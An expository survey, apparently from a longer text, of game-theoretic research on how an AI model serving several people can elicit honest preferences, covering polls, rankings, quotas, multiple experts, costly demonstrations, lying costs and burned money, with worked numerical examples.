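Suppose 80 percent say "high", so the assistant chooses 0.575. The ideals might range from 0.46 to 0.66, with an average of 0.56, or from 0.40 to 0.90, with an average of 0.65. Exactly 80 percent of people are above 0.5 in both cases, so the assistant gets the same answers and cannot tell how far people are from the middle.

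In this model, a yes-or-no poll of everyone reveals 75 percent of the variance in the population's average ideal. This happens to match the figure for one person's ideal in the earlier model, but here the remaining 25 percent matters however many people there are. Each person's expected loss is 0.0139 if the assistant asks nobody, 0.0087 if it takes the poll and 0.0069 if it knows the true average. Asking therefore reduces the loss by more than a third, even in a population of millions. If the assistant had known the distribution from the start, asking that many people would have achieved almost nothing.

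In *Eliciting information from a large population*, Kawamura (2013) found that a decision-maker surveying a random sample cannot identify the true distribution of preferences, however large the sample. Each additional respondent provides another report but reduces everyone's influence, which gives them all more reason to exaggerate. A smaller sample can therefore produce better answers, and the decision-maker may prefer to ask fewer people when it initially knows less about the population.

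## Several issues at once, and people who know the same facts

So far, each person has reported on a single matter that only they know. An assistant can also ask someone who reports on several matters which one is most important, or compare the reports of several people who know the same fact. Either method can get information from people whose reports would otherwise be worthless.

### Which task matters more

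In the earlier example, two colleagues share ten hours of an assistant's time, and when each has one task, both always say "urgent". In a variation, each has two tasks, and every task is still equally likely to be urgent or routine, independently of the others. The assistant asks each colleague which of their two tasks is more urgent, and a colleague whose tasks are equally urgent picks one at random.

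If the colleagues rank their tasks honestly, a task ranked first is urgent with probability 3/4 and a task ranked second with probability 1/4. The assistant's best response is to give each colleague about 3.3 hours for the first task and 1.7 for the second. For a colleague with one urgent and one routine task, this help is worth 4.94 after an honest ranking and 4.42 after a reversed one, so honesty is an equilibrium. No ranking can get a colleague more than five hours in total, because every ranking puts one task first and one second. On average, the help is worth 9.62 to the two colleagues together, compared with 9.49 if the assistant knows nothing and 9.88 if it knows which tasks are urgent.

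Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, proved that rankings are credible in a broad class of games with one speaker and several issues. The result requires that payoffs add up across issues and that the issues look alike in advance to both sides. The speaker must also gain at least as much from extra attention to an issue when it is more important, and the listener must want to give more attention to issues it believes are more important. The result holds even if the speaker wants unlimited attention for every issue.

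Suppose the importance of each issue is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With two issues, the listener estimates 2/3 for the one ranked first and 1/3 for the other. With N issues, the estimates are evenly spaced, and the ranking reveals (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the variance in each issue's importance. That share is 33 percent for two issues, 50 percent for three and 82 percent for ten. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that a full ranking approaches full revelation as the number of independent issues grows.

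A ranking is most useful when direct questions fail. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a speaker with a bias of 1/4 or more reveals nothing about a single issue, but can still rank several issues if the bias is the same for all of them. With a bias of 0.1, direct reports reveal 63 percent of the variance, so a ranking reveals more only if there are at least five issues. If an assistant averages people's wishes for several household settings, yes-or-no questions about each setting reveal 75 percent of the variance, and a ranking reveals more only if there are at least eight settings.

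The speaker may also prefer a vaguer ranking. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, an employer hires any student whose expected quality is above 0.6, and a professor wants as many students hired as possible. If the professor ranks all three students, the employer estimates their quality at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and hires only the first. If the professor names the top two without ordering them, the employer estimates each at 0.625 and hires both.

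Rankings also hide whatever the issues have in common. Someone whose tasks are all unusually urgent this month sends the same kind of ranking as someone whose tasks are all routine. When the stakes are unequal, the speaker may also want to rank the issue they care about most first, whatever the facts. For two issues with a bias of 1 on each, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find an informative comparison if neither issue has more than about 1.7 times the weight of the other. More issues help, since some are likely to have similar weights. If the weights differ by at most a factor of ten, six independent issues are enough to guarantee an informative equilibrium.

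### Correcting for a known favorite

A listener who knows exactly which issue the speaker favors can allow for that preference. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, studied speakers whose payoff depends only on what the listener believes. They proved that an informative comparison always exists if there are at least two issues and the listener knows the speaker's payoff formula.

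Suppose a manager has two projects, each with a value between 0 and 1 that only the manager knows. The assistant funds each project in proportion to its estimated value, and the manager gets four times as much from a unit of funding for the first project as for the second. If the assistant took "the first is better" at face value, the manager would always say it. The assistant can instead interpret the two possible messages so that the manager gains equally from both:

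| Manager's message | Estimate for the first project | Estimate for the second project | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the first | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Favors the second | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

Praising the favorite project barely raises its estimate and lowers the other project's estimate a lot, so the manager has no reason to lie. The message accounts for about 69 percent of the variance in the second project's value but only 4 percent in the first's.

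We can see why such a pair of messages exists by picturing the two values as a point in a square, with a line drawn through the center. The message states which side of the line the point is on. If we rotate the line 180 degrees, the two sides swap places and so do their payoffs, so the payoffs must be equal at some angle in between.

The manager reports facts about projects, and the assistant already knows the manager's aims. When people report their tastes, the assistant is trying to find out their aims, so the 2007 result is more relevant to them. That result requires the issues to be reasonably similar.

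### A quota of strong claims

A ranking limits exaggeration because only one thing can come first. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) extended this idea to decisions that affect several people at once.

Two flatmates have to decide whether to buy a dishwasher and whether to get a dog. On each question, each flatmate is equally likely to favor yes or no, and getting their way is equally likely to be worth 2 (a strong preference) or 1 (a weak one). When they disagree, the assistant aims to side with whoever cares more. With only one question to settle, both would always claim a strong preference, so the assistant can do no better than toss a coin when they disagree. If one of them cares more, the assistant sides with the wrong person half the time.

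Now the assistant settles both questions together and allows each flatmate exactly one "strong" claim. When they disagree on a question, it sides with the one who made a strong claim on it, and tosses a coin if both or neither did. Suppose the first flatmate wants both things, especially the dishwasher, and the second wants neither, and especially not the dog. Under this rule, they get a dishwasher and no dog. Separate coin tosses could have given them a dog and no dishwasher, which both like less.

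It is an equilibrium for each flatmate to be as honest as the quota allows. A flatmate who moved their strong claim to the question they care less about would win more often where winning is worth 1 and less often where it is worth 2. But someone who feels equally strongly about both questions has to pick one at random, so the assistant still makes mistakes.

With K decisions, each flatmate gets K/2 strong claims. Let p be the chance that a flatmate has to mislabel the strength of a given preference. Where they disagree and one cares more, the assistant chooses wrongly if both have mislabeled, and half the time if only one has. The chance of an error is p² + p(1 − p), which equals p:

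| Decisions settled together | Strong claims each | Wrong choices when they disagree and one cares more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 12% |
| 100 | 50 | 4% |

In the 2007 *Econometrica* version of their work, Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a general theorem for any finite set of options. The assistant starts with a target rule chosen so that, judged before anyone's preferences are known, no other rule would help one person without hurting another. It then sets quotas, which require each person to report each preference as often as it is expected to occur. As the number of decisions grows, everyone's average payoff in every equilibrium approaches what the target rule would give if the assistant knew all preferences. A person who is as honest as the quotas allow can secure nearly this payoff whatever the others do. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment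 on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the definition of approximate honesty. According to *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025), later work on linked decisions found quotas optimal in the settings it studied.

The theorem assumes that preferences are independent across people and decisions, that each person's payoff depends only on their own preferences, and that the assistant knows how often strong preferences occur. These assumptions matter in an office because if one colleague really has more urgent work than the others, equal quotas will treat some of it as routine.

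To enforce the quota, the assistant must also remember how many claims each person has made, and prevent anyone from getting a second quota by opening a second account. It must refuse another strong claim from someone who has run out, even if it can see that the claim is true, because people who expect exceptions have less reason to save their claims. When decisions arise one by one, quotas work only if people care enough about later decisions. People may also want to leave if they are unlucky. Jackson and Sonnenschein let anyone reject the whole package of decisions at the end, but show that letting people reject single decisions can give them a reason to lie.

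### When two people know the same fact

Research on several senders mostly concerns facts that more than one person may know, such as how well the house holds heat or how long a task will take. By contrast, no one else can confirm that a flatmate's ideal setting is 0.7.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, considered two biased experts who know the same fact, a single number, and advise a decision-maker in turn. No equilibrium reveals the fact exactly. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, and letting them rebut each other in a further round may reveal the fact exactly.

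Simultaneous reports can also reveal everything, but some of these equilibria are fragile. Suppose the best setting θ depends on how well the house holds heat, which both flatmates know, and both want the setting to be 0.05 above θ. If the assistant always follows the lower of their two claims, honesty is an equilibrium. When one flatmate is honest, the other changes nothing by overstating θ and would lower the setting by understating it, which neither wants.

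If there is a tiny chance that a flatmate has misjudged the house and believes in a random value of θ, the assistant should conclude that one flatmate made a mistake whenever the two claims differ. It can't tell which one, so its best choice is the average. A flatmate who knows that θ is 0.4 can then claim 0.5 and get the 0.45 they want. Battaglini's 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* argues that every fully revealing equilibrium about a single number depends on implausible beliefs of this kind, and fails when experts make rare mistakes.

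### Asking each person a different question

Battaglini (2002) found that a listener who needs to learn two numbers can typically learn both fully from two or more people, however large the conflict of interest. The main idea is to ask each person a question they have no reason to answer falsely.

Suppose an assistant sets a team's budgets for tools and training. Ana and Ben, two team members, both know that the best amounts are 5 for tools and 3 for training. Ana wants 2 more than the best amount for each. Ben wants 3 more for tools but agrees with the assistant about training. Each person's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the budgets and the amounts they want.

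The assistant asks Ana how much the team needs for tools and Ben how much the team needs in total. It sets the tools budget to Ana's answer and gives the rest of Ben's total to training.

| Answers | Tools | Training | Ana's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Ana overstates tools by 1 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Ben overstates the total by 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Ana wants a larger total, but her answer can only move money from one budget to the other. Ben wants more for tools, but his answer changes only the training budget. Neither gains by overstating or understating, so the assistant learns both amounts exactly.

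In general, the assistant arranges the questions so that each person's answer moves the outcome at right angles to that person's bias. With squared losses, this works for biases of any size, as long as the two biases do not lie along the same line. If Ben also wanted equal increases in both budgets, both answers would have to move money in the same direction, and the assistant could never learn the total. Battaglini's equilibrium still holds if people make rare mistakes, unlike the rule of following the lower claim.

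But it requires both people to know the facts exactly and the assistant to know the direction of each person's bias. The facts must also be able to take any value. If Ana says the team needs 5 for tools and Ben says it needs 3 in total for tools and training, training would have to get −2. Since that is impossible, the assistant must respond in some other way, which may give someone a reason to lie. Feddersen and Gradwohl, in *Decentralized Advice*, cite later work that found full revelation harder to achieve when experts are imperfectly informed or the range of possible facts is restricted.

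The method fails for two flatmates with private tastes because neither knows the other's ideal. Even if they know each other well, the assistant can set only one number on a single thermostat, so it cannot move the outcome in two independent directions.

### Many people with a little information each

Often each person knows only part of the truth. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, studied many senders who each see a noisy signal about a proposal. The senders all have the same preferences, but the receiver is keener on the proposal than they are. They all say "approve" or "reject" at the same time, and the receiver counts the approvals and decides without having committed to a rule in advance.

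In earlier models of this kind, the proposal is either good or bad, and everyone would agree about it if they knew which. Reports from a large group of senders then reveal either everything or nothing, depending on how much the senders and the receiver differ in the risks they would accept. Chen adds a middle case in which the receiver wants the proposal and the senders do not.

A numerical example shows how much damage a very unlikely middle case can do. Suppose 101 team members advise an assistant on a new tool. Each member gets an encouraging signal with probability 70 percent if the tool is good, 50 percent in the middle case and 30 percent if it is bad. Adopting the tool is worth 1 to each member if it is good and −1 otherwise. The assistant also counts benefits to other teams, so it values adoption at 2 if the tool is good, 1 in the middle case and −1 if the tool is bad.

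Without the middle case, and with good and bad equally likely, the assistant would adopt the tool if at least 51 members approved. A member's report matters only if exactly 50 of the other 100 approve. Then someone with an encouraging signal thinks the tool has a 70 percent chance of being good, and someone with a discouraging signal thinks it has a 30 percent chance, so both report honestly.

Suppose now that the middle case has a probability of one in a thousand. If everyone is honest, 48 approvals are enough for the assistant, because a count that close suggests the middle case. A member's report then matters only if exactly 47 others approve. When that happens, the tool has only about a 0.6 percent chance of being good, even if the member's own signal is encouraging, so the member should say "reject". Honest reporting therefore breaks down even though the middle case is very rare.

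Chen proved that with a moderate conflict of interest, any positive probability of disagreement makes babbling the only outcome once the group is large enough. In every equilibrium, each person's report conveys almost nothing as the group grows, and the receiver cannot fully learn the truth no matter how many people report. An assistant that could commit to a suitable random mix of two voting rules would avoid the problem.

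Feddersen and Gradwohl reached a more encouraging result by adding a second receiver. In their example, several experts advise two cities on whether to build a solar plant. The experts want a plant built if it is at least 50 percent likely to be cost-effective. One city requires a likelihood of 75 percent, and the other requires only 25 percent.

Suppose three experts each get a signal that is correct 70 percent of the time, and the plant is equally likely to be cost-effective or not. If all three report honestly, the cautious city builds only if every report is favorable, and the bold city builds unless every report is unfavorable. If only the cautious city is listening, an expert's report changes the decision only if the other two are favorable. In that case the plant is at least 70 percent likely to be cost-effective, whatever the expert's own signal, so the expert always says "build"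 and the city learns nothing.

When both cities are listening, a false "build" could also make the bold city build a bad plant. An expert with an unfavorable signal sees a 37 percent chance that the other two signals are both unfavorable and a 21 percent chance that both are favorable. If the expert gains 1 for each good plant built and loses 1 for each bad one, a false report gains the expert 0.08 on average through the cautious city and loses 0.32 through the bold one. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and both cities learn everything the experts know.

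This requires experts who share a goal, care enough about both cities, and report at the same time, and both cities must see every report. If the experts report one after another, the cities again learn nothing useful. Feddersen and Gradwohl note that the same reasoning applies to a single receiver whose preferences the experts do not know. An assistant might therefore learn more from like-minded users who are unsure whether it is cautious or bold than from users who know exactly how much evidence it requires.

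## Demonstrations and other signals that cost something

When people who share an assistant disagree, their reports tend to be less informative because they lose nothing by misreporting their preferences. An assistant can also watch what people do for themselves before it starts to help. To mislead it this way, someone might have to lose a morning to a task they dislike. In two papers from July and December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues examined when such losses are enough to keep people honest.

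### People act first, then the assistant

Their model is a multi-principal assistance game, in which one assistant serves several people with different preferences. Each person first acts in a shared world for a fixed number of steps and keeps the rewards. The assistant sees the actions but not the rewards. It then infers what each person values and acts in the same world to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards.

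A person's payoff therefore combines the value of their own demonstration with the value to them of what the assistant does afterwards. In the December paper, Fickinger and colleagues multiply the demonstration's value by a weight β. If β is 0, people care only about what the assistant will do, and if β is 1, they count both equally. The July paper weights the demonstration by α and the assistant's work by 1 − α, so β equals α/(1 − α).

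When β is close to zero, a demonstration is in effect a vote, so Allan Gibbard's results about voting apply. In 1973 he proved that if a rule involves no chance and always gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either only two outcomes are possible or one person decides alone. In 1978 he extended this to rules that use chance, showing that if such a rule always gives each person a best strategy, it must be a lottery over rules with only two possible outcomes and rules where one person's choice determines the odds.

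The theorem still applies when β is positive but small. If a misleading demonstration gains someone 0.1 through the assistant and loses them 0.5 in their own work, they still come out ahead for any β below 0.2. Economists often avoid Gibbard's theorem by assuming that preferences have a simple shape, such as one ideal point on a scale, or by letting people pay each other. Fickinger and colleagues do neither, because real tasks can have several separate good outcomes and their model has no money.

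### Pulling the average

A common way to learn from demonstrations is to describe each path by its features, such as the minutes spent on each task, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The assistant pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for the weights that make those demonstrations most likely, assuming that people usually choose paths with high rewards. With these weights, the expected features of the assistant's behavior match the average features of the demonstrations.

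People can manipulate that average in the same way as the thermostat. The flatmates' best reply extends to N people: someone who wants the average to match their own ideal features should demonstrate

N × (own ideal) − (sum of the others' demonstrations).

If the target is impossible, such as 70 minutes of cleaning in a one-hour demonstration, the person does best by getting as close to it as possible.

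Finding the closest possible demonstration is a least-squares problem. The solution is the feasible path whose features have the smallest squared distance from the target. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Designers therefore can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

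The formula models people as wanting a particular mix of features. But if someone's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the assistant exactly reproduces the average of the demonstrated features, they have no reason to mislead it. Their own path contributes 1/N of its value to what they get from the assistant, so demonstrating the path they like best also helps them most. They can have a reason to mislead the assistant if it instead uses the inferred weights to find the single best path, because a slight change in the weights can change the whole path.

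The assistant in the July experiment worked this way. It moved around a 5-by-6 grid with three features, and each path lasted 40 steps. One person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. If the other person cared only about the first feature, an honest demonstration was best for this person. If the other person cared only about the third, the solver found a path that was better for this person than the honest one.

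In December, the researchers varied β in a similar grid where one person was always honest and the other was strategic. When β exceeded about 100, the strategic person became honest too, and the sum of rewards rose markedly. This threshold depends on the solver, which weighs the value of the demonstration against the squared distance from the target features. That squared distance can exceed 1,000 for paths of 40 steps, so the threshold is a poor guide to how much more people would have to care about their own work than about the assistant's.

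### How much weight guarantees honesty

Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. The December paper also proves that if β is greater than M, then under every rule, each person's best strategy is to act as they would if nobody were watching, whatever the others do. This is because a worse demonstration loses at least 1 unit of reward, which lowers the person's payoff by at least β, and no change in the assistant's behavior could make up for this.

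The bound as printed holds only if the assistant acts for a single step. M limits the reward per step, so over T steps the assistant's behavior can be worth as much as TM. In the following example, β is greater than M, but honesty is not always best.

Three people each demonstrate for 20 steps, and the assistant then works for 20 steps. It assumes that people start with what matters most to them, so it spends all its time on the task that most people did first and breaks ties at random. One person gets 3 per step from cleaning, 2 from cooking and 0 from gardening, so M is 3. Let β be 4. If the other two started with cooking and gardening, this person's choices compare as follows:

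| First step | Own work, times β | Expected value of the assistant's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 240 | 33.3 | 273.3 |
| Cooking | 236 | 40.0 | 276.0 |

Starting with cooking is better here. If the other two had both started with cleaning, the honest start would have been better, so no single strategy is always best. The argument holds again if β is greater than TM, which is 60 in this example. A lower bound would not cover every rule, because under some rules a single step can change what the assistant does from worthless to ideal for the rest of the day.

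For rewards that are not whole numbers, the paper divides M by γ, the smallest gap between a person's highest reward and any lower one. This needs a further correction, because honesty depends on the gap in total value between the best demonstration and the next best, which can be smaller than γ if the person cannot reach their favorite square and has to choose between two similar routes.

In July, Fickinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting rounds. Each person picks an option T times, and the one they pick most often counts as their vote. The assistant then acts once, following the option that most people voted for. To change their vote, a person has to pick something other than their favorite in at least half of the rounds. If the favorite is always worth at least ε more than anything else, they lose at least εT/2 by doing this. If no option is worth more than C, they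 can gain at most C from changing the assistant's action. Honesty is therefore always best when T is greater than 2C/ε.

With C = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, for example, 13 rounds are enough. But if the assistant then acts 100 times instead of once, the possible gain is 100 times as large, and people need to demonstrate for more than 1,200 rounds.

### Three voters and three options

Even a β too small to guarantee honesty can make many people honest. Fickinger and colleagues consider a case with three people and three options. Each person's values for the options add up to 1, and every such combination of values is equally likely. Each person demonstrates one option, and the assistant chooses the option demonstrated most often, or picks at random if all three demonstrations differ.

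A person can gain by abandoning their favorite only when one of the other two people has demonstrated that person's second choice and the other has demonstrated their third. An honest demonstration then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while demonstrating the second choice makes it win. If the favorite is worth u₁ and the second choice u₂, a person who switches gains u₂ − 1/3 through the assistant and loses β(u₁ − u₂) in the demonstration.

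| Values of the options | Gain through the assistant | Cost if β = 1 | Best if β = 0 | Best if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.033 | 0.30 | Favorite | Favorite |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.10 | Second choice | Favorite |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.107 | 0.02 | Second choice | Second choice |

When β is 0, a person gains by switching if their second choice is worth more than 1/3. The three values add up to 1, so either one or two of them exceed 1/3. Each value exceeds 1/3 with probability 4/9, so the average number that do is 4/3, which means that two values exceed 1/3 a third of the time. One third of all possible preferences are therefore manipulable.

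For other weights, we can picture each set of preferences as a point in a triangle. The boundary of the manipulable region is a straight line through the point where all three options are worth 1/3, so we can find the region's share of the area by looking at the edge where the worst option is worth 0. On that edge, u₂ lies between 0 and 1/2, and switching pays if u₂ is greater than (β + 1/3)/(1 + 2β). The manipulable share is therefore

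1/(3 + 6β).

This gives a share of 1/3 for β = 0 and 1/9 for β = 1, as the December paper states. The July paper reports that the share falls by 1/9 when people demonstrate instead of announcing a choice, but a drop from 1/3 to 1/9 is 2/9.

The share of false demonstrations never reaches zero, because someone who likes two options almost equally loses almost nothing by demonstrating the wrong one. But the remaining false demonstrations misrepresent people's preferences only slightly. When β is 1, nobody demonstrates the wrong option unless their two best options are within 1/9 of each other in value.

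### What an honest demonstration leaves out

β falls as the assistant does more of the work. In the voting example, if people demonstrate once and the assistant then acts 100 times, β is 1/100 and the manipulable share is 32.7 percent, almost the same as for free votes. With ten demonstrations for each action by the assistant, the share is 1.6 percent. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement "collegial" when people produce enough of the rewards themselves that they stay honest. Such arrangements lose much of the benefit of having an assistant, since people have to keep doing the work.

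Their practical example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from what users wrote to it, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. This is plausible, although people also write differently at work for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

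People may well act in misleading ways when they give up little by doing so. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment with a music player, after which nearly half of the participants said they try to steer recommendation systems in daily life. Some said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it later. According to the paper, platforms usually treat such choices as plain evidence of taste.

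Even perfectly honest demonstrations leave out how strongly people feel. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The first person always demonstrates option 1 and the second always demonstrates option 3. Option 2 is the best compromise, but the assistant would see the same demonstrations if option 2 were worth nothing to either person. If the assistant picks option 1 or option 3, the two people together lose 0.2 in every round. The July paper proves that such losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when there are several people. With one person who chooses perfectly, the assistant learns that person's favorite and loses nothing afterwards.

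People who make random mistakes reveal more. Under the usual model, the first person would pick option 2 more often than option 3, and the assistant could infer from the frequencies how much they value each option. But someone who knows the assistant is learning from their mistakes can fake them.

A high β also discourages teaching. In the office-supplies example with one person, someone who slightly preferred staples gave up 0.02 by making one staple and one paperclip, which improved the assistant's work by 4.10. If β were above 205, they would make two staples instead and mislead the assistant about their preferences.

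### Learning a whole ranking

Fickinger and colleagues let the assistant decide which actions to carry out so that it can learn more than each person's favorite. There are as many rounds as options. Each person chooses one option per round, and the assistant carries out the choice only if that person has not chosen it before. Because people prefer to get good things sooner, they choose their favorite first, then their second choice, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking.

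An option earns 1 point each time someone chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. At the end, the assistant picks an option with probability proportional to its points. In each round, the assistant also has a small chance of stopping early and picking at random, and over all m rounds it does this half the time.

The researchers measure this method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible sum of people's values to the expected sum under the method. Each person's values add up to 1. They prove that when the number of options, m, is large, the distortion is at most a constant times √(m log m). This guarantee is weak. Leaving the constant aside, it allows a group with 100 options to end up with about a twentieth of the best possible sum.

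In the example with two people and three options, options 1 and 3 each get 4/3 points and option 2 gets 1 point. The expected sum is 0.661, which is better than the 0.6 from choosing a demonstrated favorite but slightly worse than the 0.667 from a completely random choice. A ranking shows that option 2 is in the middle for both people, but not whether it is worth 0.4 or 0.01 to them.

The guarantee does not depend on demonstrations being costly. According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022), the same scoring rule works with plain rankings, which cost nothing to send. The rule is strategyproof even with these rankings, so no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Each person assigns the same fixed set of scores and does best by giving the highest score to their favorite. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem,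 because the rule is equivalent to drawing one person at random and letting their ranking set each option's odds of being chosen.

Ebadian and colleagues also report that the distortion of any strategyproof rule grows at least as fast as √(m log m). If people report their rankings honestly, a rule that doesn't have to be strategyproof can reduce distortion to the order of √m, which is the best possible. Costly demonstrations are therefore most useful with rules that people could otherwise manipulate, such as choosing the most popular option.

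### When lying costs a little

Lying can be costly too, because a false statement may take time to fabricate, an audit may expose it, or the speaker may dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such costs to Crawford and Sobel's game, where the speaker wants an outcome higher by b than the one the listener would choose.

In the simplest version, a flatmate with type θ reports a number r between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of k(r − θ)² for lying, in addition to the usual loss from the setting. If k is 1, the flatmate dislikes misstating θ by 0.1 as much as having a setting 0.1 away from their ideal.

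People still exaggerate, but the assistant can now see through most of it. If the assistant believed every claim, a small exaggeration would be almost free and would bring the flatmate closer to their ideal, so honest claims are not an equilibrium. But each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. Suppose that each type makes a different claim. Someone who claims slightly more than their type normally would gains 2b for each unit by which the assistant's estimate rises, and pays 2k(r − θ) for each unit by which their claim rises. Both effects must balance, so

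(rate at which claims rise with θ) × (r − θ) = b/k.

In the solution, a person with θ = 0 reports honestly. The exaggeration grows with θ and levels off near b/k. For b = 0.05 and k = 1, most people overstate θ by about 0.05, and the assistant subtracts this amount. With free reports, the flatmate would benefit from exaggerating further in response, but here they would lose more from the bigger lie than they would gain.

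Full revelation is still impossible, because nobody can claim more than 1. People near the top run out of higher claims, so they all claim 1. In this example, everyone with θ below 0.931 reveals their exact type, and everyone above it sends the same report. Kartik notes that on a scale with no upper end, everyone could reveal their type however small the cost of lying. On a limited scale, his formulas give these shares of variance revealed:

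| Bias b | Free reports | k = 0.25 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 99% | 99.97% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 49% | 94% |

The flatmate benefits as well. With a bias of 0.05 and k = 1, their average loss is about 0.005, including the cost of lying. With free reports it is 0.018, because the assistant knows less about what they want.

Lying costs can also change who should decide. When reports are free and the bias is below 1/4, the listener does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice. In the heating example, the assistant's average loss would be 0.0025 if it let the flatmate set the thermostat and 0.0159 if it relied on free reports. Kartik finds that when k is at least 1/4, the listener does better by asking, whatever the bias.

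A credulous assistant has a similar effect. If the flatmate thinks the assistant is credulous with probability q, a large exaggeration risks a setting far above what the flatmate wants. Kartik shows that this is equivalent to a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), except that the penalty is smallest when the flatmate claims their ideal setting, not the truth. A 20 percent chance that the assistant is credulous gives k = 0.25.

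### Lying costs in a group

Kartik's speaker always wants a higher outcome, whereas people who share a thermostat exaggerate in both directions. We can work out their case in the same way. Suppose n people have independent ideals, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each pays k times the squared distance between their claim and their ideal. Away from the ends of the scale, there is an equilibrium in which everyone multiplies their distance from 0.5 by a factor s, where

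s(s − 1) = (n − 1)/(kn²).

If k is 1, the factor is 1.21 for two people, 1.08 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred. People in larger groups exaggerate less because a single report has too little influence to justify a big lie. The opposite happens with a naive assistant and free reports. For two people with k = 1, the assistant learns every ideal between about 0.13 and 0.87 exactly, and reports reveal 99.6 percent of the variance instead of 86 percent.

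### Why a small cost can end babbling

Very small lying costs have little direct effect on what people say, but they can rule out some equilibria. In Kartik (2004), *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, a speaker sends both a formal report that is costly to falsify and a free remark. For example, a sales agent submits a demand forecast and adds, "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual."

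As the cost of lying shrinks, everyone's formal report rises to the top of the scale, so only the remarks convey information. A listener who read only the formal reports would conclude that communication had failed.

Suppose the remarks carry no information either. Everyone still submits the highest report, although a lower one would cost people with low types less. If someone submits an unusually low report, the most reasonable conclusion is that they have the lowest type, since that type reduces its cost the most. In the heating example, a flatmate with θ = 0 would much rather have the assistant know their type than get the babbling setting of 0.5, so they would submit the low report and babbling would no longer be an equilibrium.

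Kartik proves that babbling fails in this way for any positive cost, unless it is the only equilibrium when reports are free. The result holds only if the listener interprets unexpected reports as described. It gives a reason for the test that Chen and colleagues later used to select the most informative equilibrium.

### Burned money

Lying is easier for people whose types are close to what they claim. Other signals are equally burdensome for everyone, such as paying a fee that nobody receives or waiting for no reason. Economists call this burning money. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks added it to Crawford and Sobel's game in 2000, and Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) corrected and extended their analysis.

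If people can burn enough, they can reveal everything. In the example with squared losses, a flatmate with type θ burns 2bθ, so the assistant can work out θ from the amount. Someone with type θ who burns the amount for another type t has a total loss of

(t − θ − b)² + 2bt = (t − θ)² + 2bθ + b²,

which is smallest when t equals θ. Higher types burn more because they want a higher setting and would lose more if the assistant thought their type was low.

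But this honesty leaves the flatmate worse off. The flatmate burns b on average, or 0.05 in the heating example. Adding the loss from the bias brings the average loss to 0.0525, nearly three times as much as in the best equilibrium with free reports. Full revelation also lowers the combined payoff of the flatmate and the assistant. In Crawford and Sobel's game, free reports leave a variance of at most b/3, so eliminating it gains each side at most b/3, or 2b/3 in total, which is less than the b the flatmate burns.

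The same is true of a shared thermostat. Everyone can reveal their ideal if each person burns money equal to (n − 1)/n² times the squared distance between their ideal and 0.5. For two people, the money burned is 3.5 times the reduction in their summed loss relative to the best equilibrium with free reports. For a large group, it is almost four times the reduction. If each person paid the money to the others instead, it would not be wasted.

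Kartik also found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem. They claimed that any equilibrium with free reports can be modified so that the highest types reveal themselves by burning money, while the number of informative free messages stays the same. The proof leaves out one effect of moving a cut. Without a regularity condition, Kartik could repair the construction only by giving up one message. Full revelation remains possible if people can burn unlimited amounts.

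As the limit on burning shrinks to zero, all equilibria approach those of the game with free reports. Under a strict test for how listeners interpret unexpected signals, only the most informative equilibrium remains. Kartik advises caution because the test requires higher types to burn at least as much as lower ones. This is natural with lying costs, since higher types lose less by making high claims, but burning takes the same amount from everyone.

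### When AI removes the cost

Job applications show what can happen when a signal stops taking effort to send. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short coding jobs and write a proposal with each bid. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. After workers began using AI to write proposals, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would succeed.

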